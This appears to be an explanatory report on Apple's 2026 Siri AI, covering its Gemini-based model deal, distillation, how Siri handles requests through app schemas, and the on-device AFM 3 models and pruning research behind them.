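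Many observers found Federighi's explanation evasive. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Why Apple Pivoted to a Siri Chatbot App* (2026) called the decision an "apparent about-face". In the article's most popular comment, a reader said he should have admitted that Apple changed its mind because of what customers expected, though another reader thought being able to return to a conversation was "the perfect reason" for an app. Tsai's *Siri AI Announced* (2026) called Federighi's distinction between a separate chatbot and a conversational tool "clear as mud".

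Apple did reverse itself, but on less than Gruber's phrase suggests. It still wants AI to work inside whatever people are doing, and Siri AI does more of that than anything Apple had released before. In 2025, its executives used this aim as a reason not to make a chatbot, but Apple has since dropped that argument. The two were always compatible, because a Siri that understands the screen can also hold a long conversation and save it, as Apple's rivals had already shown with their own assistants.

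The change is clearest in how Apple treats ChatGPT. In 2025, the internet comparison and the praise for OpenAI both depended on the idea that Apple could leave open-ended conversation to another company. A year later, Apple was offering that conversation itself, and its executives said little about ChatGPT except that the extension was still available. Gruber (2026) at first thought they wanted to keep attention on Siri. After Apple sued OpenAI in July, he thought the coming lawsuit was the more likely reason.

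## What does Google supply?

Apple needed Google's help to build the open-ended conversation it now offers under its own name. Apple used the output of Google's Gemini models to train at least four of the five models behind Siri AI and Apple's other AI features. The fifth and most capable model runs in Google's data centres. Siri AI does not use the Gemini chatbot.

### How Apple chose Google

In June 2025, while Apple's executives were still arguing against chatbots, Bloomberg reported that Apple was considering other companies' models. Apple tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before settling on Gemini, according to PhoneArena's *Apple will reportedly pay Google $1 billion*.

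Price probably counted against Anthropic. APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's technology would have cost Apple $1.5 billion a year, compared with about $1 billion for Google's. OpenAI was becoming a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported another theory, that Google could offer firmer guarantees on privacy and intellectual property because it owns its cloud.

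Apple's hiring of Amar Subramanya, who had worked on Gemini, probably did not determine its choice of Google, because Bloomberg had reported a month earlier that the two companies were finalizing an agreement.

At that stage, Bloomberg described a limited role for Gemini, which would handle Siri's "summarizer and planner functions", according to Neowin's *Apple to pay $1 billion per year*. A summarizer condenses what Siri has found into an answer, and a planner works out the steps a request needs. Apple's own models would still handle on-device work.

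The two companies confirmed the deal on 12 January 2026, nine days before the article on Campos, and described a broader arrangement. Their four-sentence joint statement, which Google (2026) published in full, announces a "multi-year collaboration" in which the next generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM), Apple's own family of models, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The only reason it gives is that Apple found Google's technology the most capable foundation for its models.

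### The price and the terms

The figure of $1 billion a year comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that Apple was planning to pay that amount. *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeated the figure and noted that the companies had not disclosed the terms. The later Campos article says Apple "is paying" it. Apple declined to discuss the terms with CNBC, according to Daring Fireball (2026).

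The Financial Times described the agreement as a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Cloud customers usually pay for what they use, so Apple's bill may not be fixed. It's also unclear whether the $1 billion covers everything Google now provides, because Bloomberg first reported that price for a single large model, before either company had mentioned running one in Google's data centres.

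If the figure is right, Apple is paying little for what it gets. Fortune puts the number of iPhone users at about 1.5 billion, so the cost is roughly 67 cents per user per year, though many of them have phones too old for Apple Intelligence.

In March 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini inside its own data centres. Apple could adjust the model's behaviour and use it to produce smaller models, including some that run on an iPhone. Gruber thought Apple's right to run Gemini-based models in its own data centres was the clearest sign that the deal was more than "white-labelling", or putting its own brand on another company's product.

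### Versions 10 and 11

Bloomberg's January article described two Google-built models, one for each of the Siri updates then planned. According to the full text in The Star, the spring update in iOS 26.4 would use a system that Apple called Apple Foundation Models version 10. It had 1.2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size. The model Apple was already using on its servers had 150 billion, according to PhoneArena, so the new one had eight times as many.

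Campos would use version 11, a higher-end model that Bloomberg compared to Gemini 3, which was Google's newest generation at the time. Bloomberg gave no parameter count for version 11. Version 10 would run on Apple's own servers, but version 11 might run on Google's.

Apple has not used these version numbers in public. It calls the models it announced in June the third generation, or AFM 3. The most capable of them, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is the most likely match for version 11. Subramanya told CNBC that it was comparable in quality to Google's best Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second go*. But a company can reach similar quality in several ways, so this doesn't show that Cloud Pro is the model Bloomberg's sources meant.

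### How one model learns from another

The method The Information described is called distillation. Engineers use a large model, the teacher, to produce training material for another model, the student, which is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

Suppose Apple wants a small model to pick out what a message asks someone to do. One message reads, "Dinner's moved to 7 and Priya can't drive, can you get her?" Distillation could then go like this:

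1. Engineers give the message to the teacher with the question "What do I need to do tonight?" and ask it to show its reasoning.
2. The teacher writes that Priya needs a lift, that "get her" therefore means collecting her by car, and that dinner is at 7. Its answer is "Pick up Priya before dinner at 7."
3. The engineers save the question, the reasoning and the answer as one training example. They do the same with many thousands of other messages and throw out the bad answers.
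4. They train the student on these examples. For each word of the teacher's text, the training software checks how probable the student made that word, then changes the student's parameters slightly to make it more probable next time.
5. They test the student on messages that were not among the examples.

If the training works, the student can handle a message about collecting a parcel from a neighbour, even though that message was not in its training data. It no longer needs the teacher, so it can run on a phone with no connection to Google. It contains none of the teacher's parameters, but the teacher's answers helped to shape its own.

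Anyone who can put questions to a model can train another model, the student, to copy its answers, with or without permission. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* says that Apple is paying for what Chinese AI companies allegedly do in secret. But Apple's access goes further. MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026) quotes The Information as saying that the student can also learn to imitate Gemini's "internal computations", which can work better than copying its answers.

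One common way to do this is to train the student on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher labels the message "Can you do Thursday?" and gives a 70 per cent chance that it is an invitation, 25 per cent that it is a work request and 5 per cent that it is a reminder. A student that sees all three numbers, rather than only the final answer "invitation", also learns that the message could easily have been about work, so it learns more from each example. The Information did not say which technique Apple uses.

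A student model also learns its teacher's style of answering. Google had tuned Gemini for chatbots and programming, which did not always suit Apple, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026). If the teacher answers the question about tonight with three friendly paragraphs, the student will do the same, even though Siri needs one line. Apple can edit Gemini to reduce the problem. Apple's own team was also still developing models separate from Gemini.

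### Is Siri AI just Gemini?

Siri AI is a different product from Gemini, but Apple made its models partly with Gemini's help. Google's naming makes this harder to follow. Lovejoy (2026) points out in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* that Google uses "Gemini" for both a series of models and the assistant on Android phones.

Federighi discussed Siri at a talk for journalists on 8 June. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that he said Siri does not use the Gemini app, Google's code on the iPhone, or the systems Google uses to serve its customers, and does not rely on Google Search for its knowledge. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers".

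That still leaves several ways for Apple to depend on Google, and people often confuse them.

| What Google has | How Apple uses it | Is it involved when someone asks Siri something? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini models | Their output helped train at least four of Apple's five models | No |
| TPUs, Google's own AI chips | Apple did the early stages of training on them | No |
| Data centres | They run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, on chips made by Nvidia | Only when a request goes to that model |
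| The Gemini chatbot | Not at all | No |

Even specialists mixed these up at first. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that Apple's "Gemini models" were running in Google Cloud. A day later he specified that only Cloud Pro runs there and that the others run on Apple's chips. Renting Google's data centres or TPUs wouldn't make a model a version of Gemini, because customers can use both for unrelated models.

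It is harder to say how much of Gemini is in Apple's models. Over time, Apple described Google's part more modestly. In January, Apple said its models would be "based on" Gemini. In June, it said it had developed them with Google using the technologies behind Gemini (Charlton, 2026, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*). In a research article published the same day, Apple called them "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and did not mention Gemini.

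Subramanya was more specific at the press talk. He said Apple had trained the models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This describes distillation and suggests that Apple used Gemini towards the end of the process.

But he was talking about only four of the models. He said Cloud Pro matched Gemini's quality but didn't say how Apple had made it. Many accounts overlook this. DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes him as saying the models were "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", but those words are MacRumors', from its summary of what he said about the four. Federighi's denial doesn't settle the question either, because a version of Gemini that Google supplied only to Apple would not be one that Google deploys to its customers.

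However, the research article says all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before Apple specialized them. If Cloud Pro started from the same foundation as the model on an iPhone, it is probably not an existing Gemini model with a few adjustments. But the article doesn't explain what the foundation was or how much of it came from Google.

An outside test suggests that Google's influence began early. In October 2026, Julien Simon studied the larger of Apple's two on-device models on a MacBook Pro without opening its files. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that the model's tokenizer has the same vocabulary of 262,144 entries as Gemma 3, a model that Google lets anyone download. A tokenizer cuts text into words and parts of words and gives each a number. Engineers have to choose one before training begins, because the model learns everything in terms of those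 numbers.

The match does not prove that Apple started from a Google model, since anyone can copy Gemma's vocabulary. Apple may have chosen that vocabulary to make distillation easier, because a student model can copy its teacher's probabilities much more directly if both divide text in the same way. In either case, Apple must have planned to use Google's technology from the start of training, so "refined" seems like an understatement.

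Commentators have drawn very different conclusions from the same few statements. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* calls the result "pure Apple technology and code". Willison describes a licensed "custom Gemini-derived model". MacStories takes a middle position in *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, guessing that Apple used distillation on an on-device model it was already developing, since Apple's researchers had submitted a paper on the model's unusual design in January 2025. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* still describes Siri as based on Gemini models.

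AppleInsider overstates its case, because a model trained on Gemini's answers gets some of its ability from Gemini even if it contains none of Google's code. Willison's phrase may fit Cloud Pro, but the evidence for the other four models supports MacStories better. Those four are Apple's models, trained partly on Gemini's answers.

### Can Apple do without Google?

Google makes Android, the iPhone's main competitor, so some commentators think Apple has taken a serious risk. Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, warns that Apple may come to rely too much on Google and give it leverage. Joux (2026), in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, calls the deal a risky bet because it puts Gemini on every smartphone, Android or iPhone.

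Joux's point is true of the technology but not of the product, because iPhone owners who use Siri AI don't see Google's name or open its app. Fortune suggested in January that Google might earn a share of what people buy through a Gemini-powered Siri, but that is less likely if Google has no direct contact with those buyers.

Bloomberg reported that Apple was designing Campos so that the company could replace the underlying models over time, and had tested it with Chinese models, apparently with a release in China in mind. PhoneArena wrote that Apple meant to use Gemini only until its own models were good enough. The rest of Siri, such as the software that searches a user's mail or sets a reminder, is meant to work the same way whichever model sends it instructions.

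In practice, replacing the model would take a lot of work. Two models can respond differently to the same instructions, so Apple would have to test every feature again. Simon found signs that Apple also adds a small set of extra parameters to its on-device model for each job, and Apple's catalogue lists 135 uses. If these parameters work only with the model Apple trained them for, as Simon assumes, Apple would have to remake them for a new one.

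How much Apple would lose in a break with Google depends on the model. The four that run on Apple's chips would keep working, unless the contract requires Apple to stop using them. They would probably fall behind if Apple had no equally good model to train the next generation from. Apple would immediately need somewhere else to run Cloud Pro. Its other options have also become less attractive, since it is suing OpenAI, and Anthropic reportedly wanted 50 per cent more than Google.

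Google also has reasons to keep Apple happy. It pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's browser, and those payments came to $20 billion in 2022, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case over search. That is about 20 times what Apple reportedly pays for Gemini.

The same case limits what Google can ask for in return. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through such payments. In September 2025 he let the payments continue but barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. The Siri agreement probably falls outside that ban, because Apple is buying technology, not distributing the app. But Google could not offer Apple cheaper models in exchange for making Gemini the only chatbot app on the iPhone.

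## What did Apple release, and how does the new Siri handle a request?

Apple released Siri AI, which uses the models it built with Google's help, on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27 and its other new operating systems. Developers could test it from 8 June, the day Apple announced it. MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) gave July as the start of public testing.

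People who installed the new software did not necessarily get the new Siri right away. FoxData's *iOS 27 Release Timeline Confirmed* (2026), a post from an app-marketing company, said Apple would admit people gradually through an English-language waiting list. Apple's June press releases don't mention a waiting list, but they call Siri AI a beta, or unfinished version. Gizmodo reported that Apple kept that label for the September release.

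Siri AI worked only in English at first. On 26 October Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish with the 27.2 updates, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026). Apple's other AI features support more languages, so someone with an iPhone set to German or Italian could use those that autumn but not the new Siri. Apple has also kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and out of China altogether.

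iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11, but Siri AI requires at least an iPhone 15 Pro, so many people have the new operating system without its main feature. Fewer devices can run a more powerful model that gives Siri more expressive voices and makes dictation more accurate. The table combines the device lists that Apple and Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) gave in June, before the iPhone 18 Pro came out.

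| Device | Siri AI | Extra voice and dictation features |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and iPhone 16 or later | iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max |
| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro), and models with an M1 chip or later | M4 or later with at least 12GB of memory |
| Mac | MacBook Neo, and models with an M1 chip or later | M3 or later with at least 12GB of memory |
| Vision Pro | All models | M5 model (voices) |
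| Apple Watch | Series 9, Ultra 2, SE 3 or later, with a suitable iPhone nearby | None listed |

Apple's press releases gave different lists of supported watches, and the one devoted to Siri AI started at Series 10. None of the releases lists the HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, and an Apple engineer confirmed in June that it would not get the new Siri.

Apple does not charge separately for Siri AI, but it limits daily use of some AI features because they depend on expensive server models. Apple (2026) named only image generation as an example and gave no figures. Most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, raise the limits. Lilian Rincon, who markets Apple's AI products, confirmed this at the company's September event, according to 9to5Mac.

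### What it does

iPhone users can start a conversation with Siri by swiping down from the top of the screen, as well as in the usual ways. On the iPad and Mac, Siri AI is also part of Spotlight, Apple's built-in search. When someone types a question there instead of a file name, an option appears to send it to Siri. The Siri app syncs past conversations across devices through iCloud, so one started on a Mac can continue on a phone.

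Siri AI can answer from the web, a user's own data or whatever is on the screen. In Apple's *Keynote* (2026), the presenter Justin Titi used personal data and on-screen content together on a Mac. Titi selected three quotes for a garden shed, each in a different format, and asked Siri to compare them and help pick one. Siri put the details in a table. Titi then asked which shed would fix an electrical problem that Titi's son, Luke, had mentioned. Siri searched Titi's messages and mail, found what Luke had written and recommended one of the three sheds. Finally, it drafted an email asking the supplier to deliver sooner and filled in the supplier's name and address from the quote.

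Any good chatbot could have made the table if Titi had uploaded the files, but Titi would have had to find Luke's message for the chatbot. Apple chose this example, so it shows what Siri is meant to do, not how often Siri succeeds.

Visual Intelligence, Apple's name for asking questions about what a camera or screen shows, now also works through Siri. The iPhone's Camera app has a Siri mode that can estimate the nutritional content of a meal, or read a restaurant bill so that friends in the United States can split it with Apple Cash. Mac users can select a timetable on the screen and add all its events to their calendar at once. Apple also showed a Vision Pro user looking at a backpack on a shopping page and asking whether it would do as a carry-on "for my flight in September". To answer, Siri had to identify the bag, determine its size and find the flight.

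Siri can also draft text from a description, revise it on request and comment on a user's own draft. In Mail and Messages, it can imitate how the user normally writes to a particular person. Apple gave the example of someone who sends their manager short bullet points and gets a draft in the same form.

### The software around the model

A language model can't do most of this by itself. It can write a sentence about a dinner, but other software has to supply a person's messages and carry out the model's instructions to change a calendar. Apple calls the software that coordinates this the system orchestrator. It selects the data, app actions and model needed for each request.

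The orchestrator relies on two resources stored on the device, the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox. The Spotlight index is a catalogue of the user's content that the device builds itself. After an update to iOS 27, the phone catalogues everything already on it, then adds new messages, photos and files almost as soon as they arrive. The orchestrator uses the App Toolbox to find actions that installed apps can perform. *WWDC 2026*, a report from the technology research firm Creative Strategies, describes these actions as the "tools" Siri uses to complete a request.

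The index lets people ask for things in their own words. An ordinary search for "movies" finds only messages that contain that word. Apple's semantic index can also match by meaning, so the same search can find a message that mentions only a film's title. Apple doesn't explain the method in its developer sessions, but in semantic search, a model usually turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the search words in the same way and looks for the closest matches.

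Siri AI passes everything the user says to a large language model, unlike the hybrid version that Apple abandoned. In a question session that Apple (2026) held for developers, an engineer who worked on the new Siri said that commands previously "had to be very specific", but the model can now interpret a looser request and pick the right action.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone says to an iPhone, "Find the Thai place Sam recommended and put dinner there in my calendar for Friday at 7." The first half resembles an example Apple used in June. Apple has said more about what each part of Siri does than about the order in which the parts run, so some of the sequence described here is a reconstruction.

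Siri turns the speech into text and gives it to the language model. The request contains two jobs, which have to be done in order because Siri needs the restaurant's name to write the calendar entry.

**Finding the message.** Siri first works out who Sam is. If the user knows two Sams, it may show both names and ask which one the user means. It then searches the Spotlight index for the message. Three weeks ago Sam wrote, "You have to try Lotus House, the green curry is unreal." The message doesn't contain "Thai", "place" or "recommend", so a search for those words would miss it. A semantic search can find it because green curry is a Thai dish and "you have to try" is a recommendation.

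**Calling a server, if necessary.** Sam didn't give an address, so if the user wants one, or asks whether Lotus House is open on Fridays, Siri has to look on the web. Craig Federighi said in the Apple keynote that the system fetches current information and then uses Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's server system for AI, to write the answer. Questions about photos from the camera also go to PCC.

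Apple said that the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox work entirely on the device. But a server may still receive text that Siri found in the index, such as Sam's message, if the model on the phone isn't good enough for the job. Apple also promises that PCC does not store personal data, which suggests that the servers do receive some.

**Choosing an action.** The orchestrator now searches the App Toolbox for an action that creates a calendar event. The action has blanks for details such as a title, a date and time, and a place. The model can fill in "Dinner at Lotus House" and Friday's date, and it can infer from "dinner" that 7 means 7 p.m. If the user had not given a time, Siri could ask for one.

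Before Siri runs an action, it can show the user what it is about to do and ask for approval. In a session on App Intents, the software that connects apps to Siri, Apple (2026) explained that language models are known to cause unintended side effects. Siri doesn't always ask, though. The engineer Antonio Cancio said that it may skip the question for a personal event but ask before changing one that other people are attending. So if only the user can see a dinner event, Siri would probably add it to the calendar without asking.

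To carry out the request, Siri passes the completed details to the Calendar app, whose own code creates the event and reports back what it created. Siri doesn't open the app and press its buttons as a person would, and the user doesn't have to open it either.

The app sends its result back to Siri, so the user can follow up. If the user says, "Make it 7:30 and invite Sam", Siri can change the dinner it has just added. This change affects someone else, so Siri is more likely to ask first. In Titi's other demonstration, Siri likewise wrote a message inviting a group of friends to watch a football match, but showed it to Titi to edit or approve before sending it.

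This design makes small mistakes easier to catch only when Siri asks for approval. If it picked the wrong Sam's restaurant for a private dinner without asking, the user would have to notice the error in the answer or the calendar. Asking about every action would prevent this, but people would soon tire of approving each timer and reminder, and might stop reading what they approved.

### How other companies' apps take part

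Apple makes both Messages and Calendar, so it could prepare them for Siri. Installing an app doesn't by itself give Siri AI access to it. If Sam had recommended the restaurant in another company's messaging app, Siri could search for the message only if that company had made the app's content available.

Developers provide that access through App Intents, a set of programming tools for describing what an app contains and can do. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a session for developers, demonstrates the process with an invented messaging app called UnicornChat. Dan Niemeyer, the engineer who presents it, starts with the app's contacts, conversations and messages, each of which Apple calls an app entity. He then has to match each one to an app schema, a standard description Apple has written for a common kind of content or action.

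Apple's schema for sending a message has fields for the recipient and the text. Niemeyer connects those fields to the code that UnicornChat already uses to send messages, and doesn't have to teach Siri the many ways people might ask for this because Apple has already trained its model to recognize them. A user can then ask Siri to "Send a message to Glow in UnicornChat" without opening the app.

Sending a message is only one of several things a developer may need to describe.

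| What the developer declares | Example | What Siri can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Content for the Spotlight index | The text and sender of each message | Find messages by meaning and answer questions about them |
| Actions that match Apple's schemas | Sending a message | Carry out the action on request |
| Which item each part of the screen shows | The message in each row of a conversation | Respond to "forward the last one" |
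| Formats for sharing content | A contact, in a form other apps recognize | Pass the contact to another app to make a call |
| Whether other people share an item | A calendar event with guests | Decide when to ask for confirmation |

Apple checks some of this work automatically. When Niemeyer tries to build UnicornChat with the action for sending messages but not the one for drafting them, the build fails, and Apple's programming software offers to add the missing action. The drafting action is required because Siri needs a draft to show people when it asks them to confirm.

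Siri still relies on app developers for some information that Apple's software can't check. By default, Siri treats an app's content as private to the user. If a calendar app's developer forgets to declare that an event has guests, Siri may change or cancel it without asking. Developers also have to keep the index up to date, or Siri might miss a new message or find one that the user has deleted.

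Some apps have too much content to index, or keep it on their own servers. A music service, for example, might index a person's playlists but not every song in its catalogue. In that case Siri can pass the search to the app, which returns what it finds. The app has to do the matching itself, however, and may not match a vague description as well as the index would.

Siri can also learn which app a user prefers for contacting a particular person. If a user always messages a colleague in UnicornChat, the app can report this to the phone, and Siri may choose UnicornChat the next time the user asks to message that colleague. The phone stores these reports temporarily. Apple's engineers said that only the system, not other apps, can read what an app adds to Siri's index, and that an app has to choose what it shares with others.

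### What Siri can't do without a developer's help

Siri can still read text on the screen in an app whose developer has done none of this, but it has access only to what is visible. In Cancio's example of a music app, Siri could read the song titles on an album page but could not play the third one, and it might not be able to name the artist if the name wasn't on the screen. Siri could do all of this in an app that looks the same to the user if the developer had identified the song in each row for Siri.

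Developers whose apps do something unusual have a harder problem. Apple's engineers said an app must use at least one of Apple's schemas to work with Siri AI, and Apple has written schemas only for certain kinds of app, such as mail, photo and messaging apps. In the Apple developer forum thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, zulfishah asked how to handle actions such as adding a tag to a contact, which didn't seem to fit any schema. Another developer there pointed out that Apple's own sample code includes a hiking app whose trails don't match a schema either. Its users couldn't ask Siri to compare two routes, and its developer had no way to make that possible.

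Apple offers these developers three more limited options:

- An app can let Siri open its search page with the user's words already entered. Apple's engineers recommended this for shops and food delivery.
- It can let Siri open a particular item, such as one hiking trail.
- It can set up an app shortcut, which links one action to a phrase that the developer chooses in advance.

In the restaurant example, after adding the dinner to the calendar, the user might ask Siri to book a table through a reservations app. If Apple has no schema for bookings, Siri could open the app and search for Lotus House, but the user would have to choose the time and press the button to book. An app shortcut could start a booking, but only if the user used a set phrase, much as the old Siri required.

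Developers in the forum disagreed about how strict the rule is. One who followed the engineers' question session concluded that Siri could find any content an app had indexed, and that only actions needed a schema. The engineers' answers support a narrower reading. They said that custom content can appear in Spotlight's search results and that Siri can open it, but they linked Siri's ability to answer questions about content to using a schema. So the hiking app's trails could probably appear in a search, but Siri might not be able to say which is the shortest.

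The same developer suggested a way around the rule but had not tested it. An app could contain its own AI assistant and present it to Siri as someone to message. Siri would use the schema for messages to pass on the user's request, and the app's assistant would carry it out. If this worked, it would bring back much of what Apple's schemas are meant to control, because Siri would have no information about what the message would set off.

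### Why Apple limits what apps can offer

Developers asked the engineers why Apple had not chosen something more flexible. Programs built on GPT or Claude can use "skills", which are ordinary written instructions that tell the model how to do a task. With skills, the maker of the hiking app could describe how to compare trails without waiting for Apple to write a schema.

The engineers gave several reasons for using fixed schemas. People can phrase a request the same way in any messaging app. When Apple adds a language to Siri, it can train the model on the new phrases once for all the apps that use a schema, instead of relying on thousands of developers to translate their own. And because Apple knows in advance what each action does, it can decide which ones need confirmation.

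The last reason is the strongest. A model that reads a developer's own description has to infer whether an action is risky, and the description may be careless or dishonest. But the engineers' example was sending money, and another developer in the session had pointed out that Apple has no schemas for finance. If that is right, the protection doesn't yet cover finance apps, which would need it most.

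Apple lets its software act more freely in at least one case. In iOS 27, the Passwords app can replace a weak password by going to the website, signing in and changing it, even though the website's owner has not prepared anything for Apple. Apple offers this only for eligible accounts and one well-defined task. Acting this freely in any app, for any request, would be much harder to test. Still, the feature shows that the schemas are partly a choice about risk, and Apple could relax them later.

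Creative Strategies thought that building AI into the operating system this way limits what Apple can announce, but also narrows the gap between what it promises and what people get. That seems right for Apple's own apps, which the company can prepare before an announcement. It is less certain for other apps, because what people get there depends on work by those apps' developers.

Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, reported that in July the third test version of iOS 27 let Siri read information from other companies' apps, but the only examples anyone had found were electric car apps that reported how much charge was left. A screenshot showed it working with Tesla's app, but it didn't work when Lovejoy's colleague Fernando Silva tried it with his own electric car. Most drivers couldn't know in advance whether Siri would work with their car's app, because an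 app that works with Siri looks the same as one that doesn't.

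## Which AI models does the new Siri run on?

The system orchestrator picks a model for each request, in addition to finding data and choosing app actions. The AFM 3 family, which Apple announced in June 2026, has five models. Four work mainly with language, and one makes images.

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Main jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Most devices that support Siri AI | General work with text and images |
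| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion in use at a time | Apple's most powerful devices | The same, plus expressive voices and better dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not published | Apple's servers | Everyday server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not published | Apple's servers | Creating and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not published | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that take several steps |

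Apple hasn't confirmed that any of these is the 1.2-trillion-parameter model Bloomberg described in January, or explained how the orchestrator chooses between them. Siri's open-ended conversation probably depends on the servers. In a technical report on the previous generation, Apple (2025) wrote that its 3-billion-parameter on-device model was "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge" and recommended it for jobs such as summarizing and rewriting text. Core, the successor to that model, is no larger.

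Until 2026, every device that supported Apple Intelligence ran the same on-device model. In *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the company's staff confirmed that this was about to change and advised developers to "plan to have different models". An iPhone 17 Pro, for example, runs Core Advanced, while an ordinary iPhone 17 runs Core, so the same app may now give better answers on one new iPhone than on another.

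### Fitting 20 billion parameters into a phone

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Core is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so the chip has to read all 3 billion of them many times a second. Only working memory (DRAM) is fast enough for this, and the model shares that memory with the operating system and every open app. Flash storage, where a phone keeps its photos and apps, is much larger but far slower.

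The amount of memory a model needs depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits the device uses to store each one. Engineers often use 16 bits per parameter. Apple compressed its 2025 on-device model to 2 bits per parameter, but has not said what it uses for Core Advanced. For illustration, the following figures assume 2 bits again.

| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
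| 20 billion (all of Core Advanced) | 40GB | 5GB |
| 4 billion (the most it uses at once) | 8GB | 1GB |
| 3 billion (Core) | 6GB | 0.75GB |
| 1 billion (the least Core Advanced uses) | 2GB | 0.25GB |

The assumption is probably close. When Simon watched Core Advanced run, the Mac was reading it from a 4.95GB file in flash storage.

Even 5GB would be a lot to keep in working memory all day on a device with 12GB, since people want most of that for other things.

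Many large models already reduce computation by using only some of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters belong to groups called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. The device still has to keep all the experts in fast memory, because the next token may need different ones.

Loading experts from flash as needed would take too long. Suppose flash storage delivers 2GB a second and each token needs 0.5GB of experts not yet in working memory (both figures are invented). The phone would spend a quarter of a second loading experts for each token, so it could write at most four tokens a second. If it could use the same experts for 32 tokens, loading would add less than a hundredth of a second per token.

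Core Advanced saves time in this second way. It picks experts for a whole prompt instead of for each token:

1. A small, dense part of the model reads the prompt and selects a set of experts.
2. The device copies those experts from flash into working memory, unless they are there already.
3. It combines them with "shared experts", which the model uses for every request. Together they form an ordinary dense model with 1 to 4 billion parameters.
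4. This smaller model writes the answer. Every so often, the selecting part chooses again and the device swaps some of the experts.

Apple says only that the model reselects experts "periodically". On Simon's Mac, it did so about every 32 tokens, or a couple of dozen words. The shared experts make up a high percentage of the active parameters, so each swap is small.

Apple decides in advance how many parameters each kind of task may use. Siri's new voices and dictation use 1 billion. For a harder task, the device can load more experts, so it doesn't need several models of different sizes.

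The memory savings are large. Simon found that Apple's software was holding 2.0 GiB of working memory two seconds after a long request (a GiB is about 7 per cent more than a GB). That included 0.7 GiB for separate safety models, whose names suggest they screen requests. An open model of the same class, built in the usual way, held about 15 GiB.

These figures make it less obvious why Apple limits Core Advanced to so few devices. At 2 bits per parameter, its active parameters need at most a third more memory than Core's. This estimate leaves out other uses of memory, such as the model's record of the conversation. The speed of the chip and of the flash storage may also matter. Apple says only that it optimized the model for its most capable chips.

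### The research behind Core Advanced

Core Advanced is based on *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which adapts pruning, an established way to make a model smaller by removing the parameters that contribute least. Ordinary pruning removes them permanently, so the remaining parameters are a compromise between subjects, such as programming and history, that rely on different ones. The paper's method prunes the model afresh for every prompt.

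A second, much smaller model with 302 million parameters reads the prompt and scores each part of the main model's feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a language model's parameters. The software keeps the highest-scoring parts and ignores the rest.

In simplified form, a feed-forward block calculates σ(XW₁)W₂, where X represents the text, W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters, and σ is a simple function that acts on each number. The pruned block calculates (σ(XW₁) ⊙ m)W₂, where m is a list with a 1 for every column of W₁ to keep and a 0 for every column to drop, and ⊙ means multiplying the numbers one by one. A 0 makes a column's result zero, so the matching row of W₂ adds nothing to the output and the software can skip both.

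The two models have to be trained together because the main model must work with whatever parameters the small one selects. Hou and colleagues first divided ordinary text into chunks. From each chunk, the small model selected the parameters that the main model would use to predict the next one. The researchers adjusted both models to improve these predictions, then trained the pair on several million examples of instructions and good responses.

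They tested main models with 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters, each using 3 billion of them per prompt. The results for the 9-billion-parameter model show how much of a larger model's ability the method preserved.

| Test (higher is better) | Dense model, 3 billion | 9 billion, using 3 billion per prompt | Dense model, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, average of three tests | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
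| Planning the use of software tools | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
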